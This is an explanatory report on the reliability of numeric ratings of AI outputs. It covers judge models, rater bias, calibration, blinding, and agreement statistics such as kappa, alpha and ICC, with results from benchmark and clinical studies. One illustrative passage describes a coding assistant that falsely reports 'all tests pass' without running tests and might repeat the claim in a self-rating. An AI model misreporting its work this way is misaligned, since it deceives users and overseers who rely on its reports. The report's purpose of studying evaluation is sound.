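# The Reliability of Numeric Ratings of AI Model Outputs

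## What a numeric rating claims

A numeric rating of an AI model's output is a number on a fixed scale that a *rater*, either a person or an AI model, assigns to what the model wrote or did. A *judge model* is an AI model that rates other models' outputs. Evaluators use numeric ratings for qualities that a program cannot look up or count, such as helpfulness, clarity or honesty.

Suppose an evaluator reads twenty transcripts of a coding assistant and writes "estimated honesty 7.5 out of 10". The note alone shows only that one evaluator settled on 7.5 on one occasion. It doesn't show that the assistant is mostly honest, that it is more honest than an assistant rated 6, or that another evaluator would have chosen a similar number. An *estimated rating* is a number like this one, which rests on the rater's own judgement and comes with no report of a check.

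The evaluator may well be a judge model, mainly because of cost and volume. RAND describes the cost and slowness of expert human graders as an obstacle to evaluation at scale, and a judge model can score thousands of transcripts overnight. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) counted evaluation methods in 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of papers used judge models before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported comparing a judge model's scores with human ones, so most papers that used a judge did not show that its scores matched those people would give. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper, questions whether judge models are as cheap and scalable as their users assume.

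### Four parts of one score

Four things contribute to the 7.5. The first is the assistant's behaviour, meaning the score these transcripts deserve. The second is the rater's habitual strictness or leniency, which moves all of that rater's scores in the same direction. The third is the rater's expectations, which affect scores more selectively. For example, a rater who has heard that this assistant is trustworthy may read an ambiguous passage kindly. The fourth is noise, the variation when the same rater scores the same transcripts again.

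Imagine four evaluators, each with a different assistant to rate, who all write 7.5:

| Evaluator | Behaviour | Strictness (−) or leniency (+) | Expectation | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 6.0 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Carla | 6.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Dev | 8.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 7.5 |

The assistants differ by as much as 2.5 points, but the reports are identical. Nobody can separate a single score into its parts, but a large enough experiment can estimate how much each part contributes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judge models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and then divided the variation in the scores by source. Differences between essays accounted for 56.7% of the variation, differences in the judges' strictness for 16.7%, and run-to-run noise for 7.8%. Another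 14.3% came from particular judges scoring particular essays unusually high or low, and the remaining few per cent were related to the essay topics.

If the judges had any expectations, the effect would be part of that 14.3%, because expectation raises a rater's score for one thing and not for the others. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, includes a similar component in its own breakdown, a rater's "model-specific quirks". The 56.7% measures what the twelve judges' scores have in common, so it would include any mistake that all twelve made in the same way.

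**Repeat ratings** reveal only noise. Over many repeats, Dev's scores would average 8.0, while Ana, Ben and Carla would keep giving 7.5, and only Ana would be right. The amount of noise varies greatly between judges and tasks. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge model on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a judge model gave identical scores across three runs on 94% of items, with its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) at zero. Replication "sharpens a biased estimate", as Sunkavalli puts it, because averaging over repeats reduces the noise but leaves Ben's leniency unchanged.

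**A second rater** brings a different strictness and perhaps different expectations. If neither shifts the second rater's score, Ben's assistant gets a 6.0, which is 1.5 points from the first rating. The gap does not show which rater is off, or why. Still, a second rater can reveal a problem that repeated ratings by the first would miss. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used two judges, and the one whose repeated ratings were so consistent agreed only moderately with the other (0.627 on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect, just under the customary minimum of 0.667).

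To find out which raters are inaccurate, an evaluator needs *reference labels*, which are scores or verdicts to compare theirs with, usually from human experts. **Calibration** means checking a rater's scores against reference labels and correcting them if necessary, so that the rater's 7 means the same as a 7 in the labels. For example, if Ben scores thirty transcripts that experts have already scored, and his scores are 1.5 points higher than theirs on average, the reader subtracts 1.5 and the assistant's rating drops to 6.0.

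In practice, leanings can be large. Sunkavalli's most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below them, yet all twelve judges correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed these differences. A judge can also make one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were known from how Zhu built the answers. The model credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which made it lenient by about half a point per answer.

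Calibration can make a rating less accurate. Suppose Carla calibrates on transcripts from assistants she has no opinion about and turns out to be half a point too strict. The reader then corrects her 7.5 to 8.0, which moves the score further from the 6.0 that her assistant deserves. The calibration set captures her usual strictness but not the effect of her expectation about her own assistant. Even when raters have no such expectation, correcting for average strictness leaves much of the error. When Sunkavalli adjusted each judge with 100 human-scored essays, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. On some sets of English essays, the judges were also relatively harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which no single offset can correct.

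**Blinding** means hiding from the rater anything outside the output that could affect the score, such as the model's name or the result someone hopes for. It would have revealed how much Carla's expectation affected her score. With the name hidden, she gives the output 5.5, which is two points lower. Adding the half point for strictness brings the score to 6.0.

Blinding can also be partial. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read pairs of research reports with the system names removed. They also saw a judge model's score and reasoning for each criterion, and marked the two together as reasonable or unreasonable. They answered "reasonable" 97.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the scores were defensible, but much weaker evidence that the annotators would have given those scores themselves, since a person who finds an 8 reasonable might have found a 6 reasonable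 too.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is when the same rater repeats the rating or a different rater does it. In AI policy, the word has an unrelated meaning, a system's ability to work without failure. Princeton University researchers use it that way in comments to NIST, the US standards institute, about agents that perform as required over a given time. In this report, the word always refers to scores.

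*Validity* is how well a score measures the behaviour it is named after. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) call a measurement valid when people can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the concept it is meant to assess, and they want evaluators to define that concept first. Honesty takes work to define. One evaluator may take it to mean that the assistant states no falsehoods, and another that it also volunteers bad news, so a 7.5 from each can mean different things.

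A score needs some reliability to be valid, because a number that varies at random cannot measure anything. But a reliable score can still be invalid. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

Two raters can make the same mistake. Suppose that in eight of the twenty transcripts the coding assistant writes "all tests pass" without having run any tests. Two evaluators read the conversation but not the log of commands. Both find the assistant frank and pleasant and rate it 7.5, then give the same rating a month later. Their ratings agree perfectly with each other and over time, but a third evaluator who reads the log gives the assistant a 4.

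*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together and one was given the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, a judge model's hallucination score for the team rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took the increase as error spreading from agent to agent. But the judge had instructions to flag any statement that conflicted with the facts, and it flagged agents for mentioning the wrong city even when they were reporting that the booking record was wrong.

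Rodrigues then had three judge models from three companies relabel the saved outputs, this time separating what an agent asserted from what it reported as someone else's claim. The effect reappeared at +0.20 when every mention counted, but was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, when only assertions counted. The problem was the original question, so asking it of more judges would have produced more agreement on the wrong answer. Rodrigues withdrew the original claim, though no human labels have yet confirmed the new scores, and some later runs with other judges and prompts found small increases.

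Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judge models make the same mistakes. They gave the models pairs of responses, asked which was better, and compared the verdicts with reference labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For a panel of ten weaker judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ten votes provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Strong models overlapped more in their errors than weak ones did, and the experiment does not show why. Agreement among three top models on the 7.5 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

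A single judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 short answers three times, from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were on average 23 points too high. The other repeated its score on 92.3% of the answers, with a correlation of 0.340 and scores on average 10 points too high. The human raters, who did not see the models' scores, agreed with one another almost perfectly (an average correlation of 0.967), so human disagreement cannot explain the gap. The models had seven and eight billion parameters and were far from the best available, so these figures should not be applied to stronger judges.

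A reliability figure can depend almost entirely on how much the rated answers differ from one another, rather than on the rater. Zhu computed a standard coefficient from Haiku's checklist marks, using a single run and no reference labels, and got 0.522. The same calculation on the error-free marks gave 0.523, so the coefficient could not distinguish Haiku from a flawless judge. To support a claim about the judge itself, Zhu asks for reference labels or tests that vary the wording of the instructions.

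Reference labels can be wrong as well, even when they come from humans. Evaluators usually collect several human ratings of an item and merge them into one "gold" label, a practice that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Merging hides the cases where more than one rating was reasonable. Labels can also reward the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a published set of labels that a rule based only on response length reproduced better than the judge model did. In the honesty example, the third evaluator's 4 is a better reference than the two 7.5s because that evaluator looked at the log.

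### Three things called "self-reported"

"Self-reported score" can mean three things: an evaluator's own estimate, like the 7.5; a model's rating of its own work, such as the coding assistant's answer of 9 when asked how honest it has been; or a result that a developer publishes about its own model. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, refers to the third kind when it advises outside testers to compare their results with "developer-reported scores". A developer's figure is often a plain count of correct answers, and the doubts about it concern test conditions and incentives more than anyone's judgement. This reference covers only evaluators' estimates and models' ratings of their own work.

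When a model rates itself, the behaviour being tested can affect the rating. An assistant that falsely claimed to have run its tests may well repeat the claim when asked about its honesty, so a self-rating of 9 would also need checking. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies a similar kind of self-report, models' descriptions of their own behaviour, and uses judge models to decide whether a description is right. Six more raters then checked the judges' labels: two AI models, three volunteers and the paper's first author, who presumably had some expectations about the results.

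## Twenty-one AI judges compared with human verdicts: agreement beyond chance

Two raters sometimes agree by luck, so a report that a judge model matched human verdicts 85% of the time is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have matched by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) corrected for this in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judge models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The corrected figures were far below the raw ones, by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, though chance probably explains less than half of that drop.

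The judges in this study chose the better of two answers instead of giving a number. The reliability questions are the same as for a score out of ten, and chance agreement is easier to work out for a choice. (For numeric scores, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from real differences between items.)

### Three benchmarks, three protocols

Norman and colleagues used three sets of answer pairs, each with reference labels for the better answer.

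| Benchmark | Pairs | What the reference label records | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | The answer that human raters preferred | A, B or tie |
| JudgeBench | 350 | The answer that is correct | A or B |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | The "chosen" answer in a preference pair | A or B |

In the agreement protocol, all 21 judges evaluated the answers in all three benchmarks, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the labels. In the consistency protocol, 17 of the judges repeated MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times. In the bias protocol, the researchers had all 21 judges evaluate every MT-Bench pair in both orders to test whether an answer's position or length affected the verdict.

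Every judge received the same prompt and ran at temperature zero. The researchers disabled or limited the reasoning that some models do before answering, so the results may understate how well those models perform with full reasoning. All runs took place in March and April 2026.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two evaluators read the same 100 transcripts and flag the dishonest ones. Each flags 10, but they have only 2 in common. Each therefore flags 8 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 82. The evaluators agree on 2 + 82 = 84 transcripts, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.84.

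The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is how often the two evaluators would agree if each flagged transcripts at random. Each would flag a given transcript with probability 0.1, so both would flag it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unflagged with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82, and the evaluators' actual agreement was only 0.02 higher.

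Since agreement cannot exceed 1, the most they could have beaten it by is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. *Cohen's kappa* is the margin they achieved as a share of the margin available:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. A common convention calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though the cut-offs are based on opinion.

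Now suppose each evaluator flags 50 transcripts and they again agree on 84, made up of 42 that both flagged and 42 that neither did. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. Raw agreement is unchanged, but kappa is six times as high.

### When the behaviour is rare

Safety violations and outright lies are often rare in the transcripts that evaluators read, which raises raw agreement. In the first example, an evaluator who flagged nothing would agree with either of the other two on 90 transcripts, more than those two agree with each other. *Rating Roulette* gives a more extreme case, in which one of two labels applies to 95% of the items and raters who assign labels at random in that proportion agree 90.5% of the time.

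Critics of kappa say it is too low when one label dominates, even for raters who do well. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of scores for one quality matched exactly on 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. This would happen if, for example, one rater took a point off four items and the other took a point off two different ones. Such raters never agree about which items have a flaw, so a value near zero is fair. It is also very fragile, because kappa would have been 0.26 if just one of the second rater's deductions had been on an item the first rater also marked down.

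Kappa breaks down completely when one side uses only one label. The standard setup for RewardBench puts the better answer in position A every time. A judge that is right on 94% of the pairs then says "A" on 94% of them, chance agreement is also 0.94, and kappa is zero however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues had predicted that RewardBench would be useless for this reason, but shuffling the positions fixed the problem. (They write that p_e "collapses" in the unshuffled version. By the formula, it rises until it equals p_o.)

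Two alternatives change how chance agreement enters the formula. *PABAK*, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, fixes it at 1/k for k categories, whatever the raters did. For two categories this gives 2p_o − 1. *Gwet's AC1* uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one label becomes more common. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters flag. The two pairs of evaluators would get these figures:

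| | 10 flags each | 50 flags each |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that both flag | 2 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Researchers who validate judge models use these alternatives. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and relies on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which covers simulated legal conversations, counts a PABAK of 0.70 as strong agreement between judge and humans and 0.60 to 0.69 as moderate. By that standard, the evaluators with 10 flags each fall just short of strong agreement, although they share only two flags. Their AC1 is higher than that of the evaluators who share 42 flags.

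AC1 also needs its own scale of verbal labels. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same diagnoses of one personality disorder by one pair of clinicians gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Because of such differences, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's labels to AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected measures, which is safer. For a rare behaviour, the most useful addition is the number of flags the raters share.

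Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make a different objection. If the reference labels are trustworthy, they argue, an evaluator wants to know how accurate the judge is, and agreement corrected for chance is the wrong quantity. They recommend *Youden's J*, the share of real violations that a judge catches minus the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. (Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on violations and on harmless responses, carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1.)

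One of their examples has 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge A scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49), but Judge B scores higher on Cohen's kappa (0.42 to 0.38). If violations and harmless responses were equally common, Judge A's kappa would rise to 0.61, even though it would be no better at telling them apart.

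The choice matters when an evaluator uses the judge to compare models. If one model commits violations 10 percentage points more often than another, Judge A will show a difference of 6.1 points on average and Judge B one of 4.9, because the judge's errors multiply the true difference by J. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both models, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge may be false if the judge favours its own model family. In their simulations, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. They did not include kappa in this comparison.

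J treats one set of verdicts as the truth, so it cannot replace kappa for two evaluators of equal standing. It can still test whether the kappa of 0.11 understated their agreement. Whichever evaluator is the reference, the other flags 2 of the 10 transcripts the reference flagged and 8 of the 90 it did not, so J is also 0.11. The two evaluators do disagree about which transcripts are dishonest.

### Krippendorff's alpha

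Cohen's kappa handles two raters at a time and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally serious. *Krippendorff's alpha* has neither restriction, because it works from the distances between pairs of ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item or rater. Alpha is 1 if ratings of the same item are identical and 0 if they are, on average, as far apart as ratings drawn at random.

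The evaluator chooses the distance to suit the scale. For categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numeric scores, it is usually the squared difference, so the distance is 1 between a 7 and an 8 and 36 between a 3 and a 9. For ranked categories, it depends on how many of the ratings lie between the two. The calculation needs only pairs of ratings, so it works for any number of raters, and an item that one rater skipped still counts if at least two others rated it.

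For the evaluators with 10 flags each, D_o is 0.16, the share of transcripts on which they differ. The pool holds 20 flags among 200 ratings, and two random draws from it differ with probability 0.181. Alpha is therefore 0.12, close to the kappa of 0.11, so rarity affects the two measures similarly. The small difference comes from alpha's correction for sample size.

Kappa and alpha differ more when raters use the labels at different rates. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, whereas alpha pools everyone's labels. If one rater says "tie" much more often than another, alpha is lower than kappa. This helps explain the MT-Bench results.

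### Results on the three benchmarks

These five judges show the range that Norman and colleagues found. Each cell gives raw agreement with the reference labels, then kappa, then the judge's rank by kappa among the 21.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 / 1st | 0.964 / 0.841 / 2nd | 0.956 / 0.898 / 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 / 0.489 / 2nd | 0.956 / 0.875 / 1st | 0.943 / 0.879 / 4th |
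| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 / 5th | 0.664 / 0.283 / 20th | 0.892 / 0.769 / 17th |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 / 0.430 / 17th | 0.868 / 0.715 / 5th | 0.920 / 0.834 / 10th |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 / 0.406 / 18th | 0.645 / 0.289 / 19th | 0.829 / 0.616 / 21st |

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example of why one benchmark is not enough for choosing a judge. It ranks above GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it picks the correct answer in only about two thirds of the pairs, when random guessing would be right in half. Norman and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks measure different abilities, since an answer that people like may still be wrong.

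Llama's high rank on MT-Bench also means less than it seems to, because the kappas of all 21 judges fall within a range of 0.135 there, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench. Llama, in 5th place, is only 0.03 ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15th. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, but with 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone gives each kappa a margin of roughly ±0.03. Comparisons between judges are somewhat more precise because they all judged the same pairs. On JudgeBench, with 350 pairs, the margin is about ±0.10, which is still small compared with the gap between Llama and the leaders.

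### How much of the gap is chance

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement (0.849) and kappa (0.511) to the correction for chance. However, their raw figure excludes ties, and they do not state whether kappa does too. If kappa includes ties, the two figures describe different sets of pairs, and part of the gap comes from that difference rather than from the correction.

The kappa formula can test whether both figures came from the same pairs. If they did, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. With only A and B left as labels, the judge and the humans would both have to prefer the same position about 81% of the time. But the paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced. Two balanced labels put chance agreement at 0.50, which would give Gemini 3.1 Pro a kappa of 0.70. The paper's own figure for chance on this benchmark, one third, would give 0.77.

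The other judges' results also point to ties. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same raw agreement, 0.845 and 0.843, but their kappas are 0.486 and 0.440. With balanced labels and the same pairs, the kappas would differ by only 0.004. Alpha is also lower than kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, while the two are identical to three decimals on RewardBench, which has no ties. One would expect this if people and judges called ties at different rates and both measures included them.

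Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the votes. After correction for chance, taking all labels as equally likely, the 85% becomes a kappa of 0.70 and the 66% becomes 0.49. The 85% without ties and the kappa of 0.49 with ties are almost the same pair of numbers that Norman and colleagues report for the best judges of 2026.

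A rearrangement of Cohen's formula shows how much of the gap chance can explain:

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

With two equally common labels, p_e is 0.5 and the last fraction equals 1, so the gap is simply the judge's error rate. Averaged over the 21 judges, in percentage points, the comparison looks like this:

| Benchmark | Average error rate | Reported gap | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
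| MT-Bench | 17.0 | 38.6 | 21.6 |
| JudgeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| RewardBench | 8.8 | 10.4 | 1.6 |

Chance accounts for nearly the whole gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench it accounts for 17 of the 38.6 points, and the rest most likely comes from ties.

The formula also contradicts the paper's explanation of why the gap narrows from one benchmark to the next. Norman and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a move from balanced three-way labels to imbalanced two-way labels, "exactly as Cohen's correction predicts". But for a given error rate, the correction widens the gap after such a move. The gap is half the error rate with three balanced labels, equal to it with two balanced labels, and 4.6 times as large as it with labels as lopsided as those in the 10-flag example. RewardBench has the smallest gap because the judges make the fewest errors there, and shuffling has balanced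 its labels anyway.

The 0.511 figure is still valid, because calling a tie when people see a clear winner is a real disagreement, and a figure that excludes ties leaves it out. Anyone whose application depends on ties should use 0.511, while 0.70 is enough if the judge only needs to recognise clear preferences.

People disagree about these answers too, so 0.511 does not show that the judge is mediocre. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, with ties included, pairs of people agreed on 63% of votes in the first turn of the conversations and 67% in the second, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. *Rating Roulette* found an alpha of 0.478 between human raters on MT-Bench. The best judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, which may be why the benchmark separates the judges so poorly.

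### Repeating the same verdict

*Test-retest reliability* is a rater's agreement with itself on the same items. Norman and colleagues measured it as Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs, treating each run as a separate rater. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench.

*Rating Roulette*, by Haldar and Hockenmaier, reports much lower values. They ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench and on SummaC, a benchmark for judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. The accuracy columns give the percentage balanced accuracy on SummaC, measured against human labels.

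| Judge | Self-agreement (alpha), SummaC | Self-agreement (alpha), MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run (± standard deviation) | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

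The most consistent of these judges has an alpha of only 0.563 on MT-Bench. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 on the same benchmark. The settings probably explain most of the difference. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6, let the models reason first, and calculated alpha with a different distance and a smaller selection of pairs.

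In the essay-scoring study described earlier, Sunkavalli also found that using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero caused between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge. It changed strictness by at most 9 points on the 1,000-point scale. High test-retest reliability at temperature zero is therefore partly due to the setting, and the same judge will probably be less reliable at a higher temperature.

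Haldar and Hockenmaier argue against turning the randomness off because accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points when they did. These drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that turning it off reduces accuracy. Taking the majority vote of three runs had a clearer benefit, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, more than one standard deviation for every judge.

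Three runs may be too few for close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for more than a quarter of the questions the figure was over 20%. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these reversals may reflect a preference for one position rather than random noise.

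### Favouring a position

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, and it was severe in early judge models. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1's in only 23.8%, mostly because Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first.

Repeating a run in the same order cannot detect position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, even though its choices would not depend on what the answers said. Norman and colleagues looked for less extreme cases, with test-retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10, and found two. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Qwen's reliability was the highest of all the judges in the consistency protocol.

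The size of the position bias is less certain than its existence, because the published figures appear not to match the paper's definition. The paper shows every pair in both orders and defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to position A. A judge that prefers the same response in both orders picks each position once, so only reversed verdicts can move the share away from 50%. Qwen reversed 18.9% of its MT-Bench verdicts. Even if every reversal favored the same position, its bias would be half of that, or about 0.095, leaving ties aside. The published figure is 0.192, about twice that limit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure has the same discrepancy. The published figures may measure the difference between the two positions' win rates, or the calculation may have included ties.

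Under the stated definition, neither judge would pass the 0.10 threshold. Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts when pairs were repeated in the same order, but changed almost one in five when the order was reversed. On JudgeBench, reversing the order changed 36.7% of its verdicts.

Length mattered much less than position. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists those answers contained, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. Deliberate padding is a harsher test than natural differences in length, so current judges may still favor padded answers despite the new result.

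To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise they record a tie. This rule removes the advantage of coming first, but a judge whose verdict often changes with the order will return many ties. For Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, more than a third of the verdicts would be ties, even though one answer to each question is correct and the other is wrong.

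## Clinical advice in Rwanda: agreement on a numeric scale

A study in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026) compared judge models with Rwandan doctors on 524 pairs of medical questions and answers. Both groups gave scores from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* that the best judges matched the doctors on only 4 of the 11. Some judges were consistently too harsh and others too lenient. The judges also did worse on text in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and missed demographic bias that the doctors had noticed.

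### How the doctors scored

A companion study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), describes where the doctors' scores came from. Community health workers, who provide frontline care with limited training, recorded thousands of questions about typical patients. Local clinicians and five AI models answered them. Six senior doctors then evaluated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. For each question, they read one clinician's answer alongside the models' answers.

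Most of the criteria came from Google's evaluation of its medical model Med-PaLM 2. They include agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, and the extent and likelihood of harm. After consulting local stakeholders, the researchers added or adapted two more, which cover understanding of the local context and bias based on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or income.

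The doctors worked in two groups of three, each with two evaluators and a supervisor, and each group took half of the questions. The two evaluators scored the answers separately, then compared scores. If their scores on any criterion differed by more than one point, they discussed the difference and tried to resolve it, which makes the final scores less independent than the first ones. The researchers removed 18 questions on which the evaluators could not resolve their differences, leaving 506.

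The two scores in every remaining pair therefore differ by at most one point. Whether this is good agreement depends on how much the answers differ from one another, so judging it requires some statistics.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Basic Cohen's kappa doesn't account for the size of a disagreement, which matters for numeric scores. Many researchers instead use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

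Suppose one doctor rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another rates the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between their ratings is 1, yet they disagree about every answer. If the clinic withholds any answer rated below 3, it would withhold one answer based on the first doctor's ratings and two based on the second's.

Relying on correlation to measure reliability is a common mistake. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores did this. According to the review, correlation is inadequate because it ignores systematic error.

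The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) does count systematic error, at least in its absolute-agreement form. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall average, the real difference between this answer and the others, the rater's strictness, and noise. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

ICC = σ²_answers / (σ²_answers + σ²_strictness + σ²_noise)

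In the example, the noise is zero because the gap between the doctors is always one point. The average scores of the four answers are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which have a variance of 1.67. The doctors' averages are 3.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 0.5. The ICC is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77.

Real data contain noise, and noise also makes the answers' averages vary. The usual formula for *n* answers and *k* raters corrects for this:

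ICC = (MS_answers − MS_error) / (MS_answers + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k/n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

Each MS is a mean square, a measure of variation from the analysis of variance. MS_answers is *k* times the variance of the answers' averages, MS_raters is *n* times the variance of the raters' averages, and MS_error measures the variation left after removing both kinds of difference. Here they are 3.33, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 1), again 0.77. An ICC below 0.5 means strictness and noise together add more variation to the scores than differences between the answers do. Many researchers call values above 0.8 or 0.9 good or excellent, though Liljequist and colleagues say the value an evaluator needs depends on the use.

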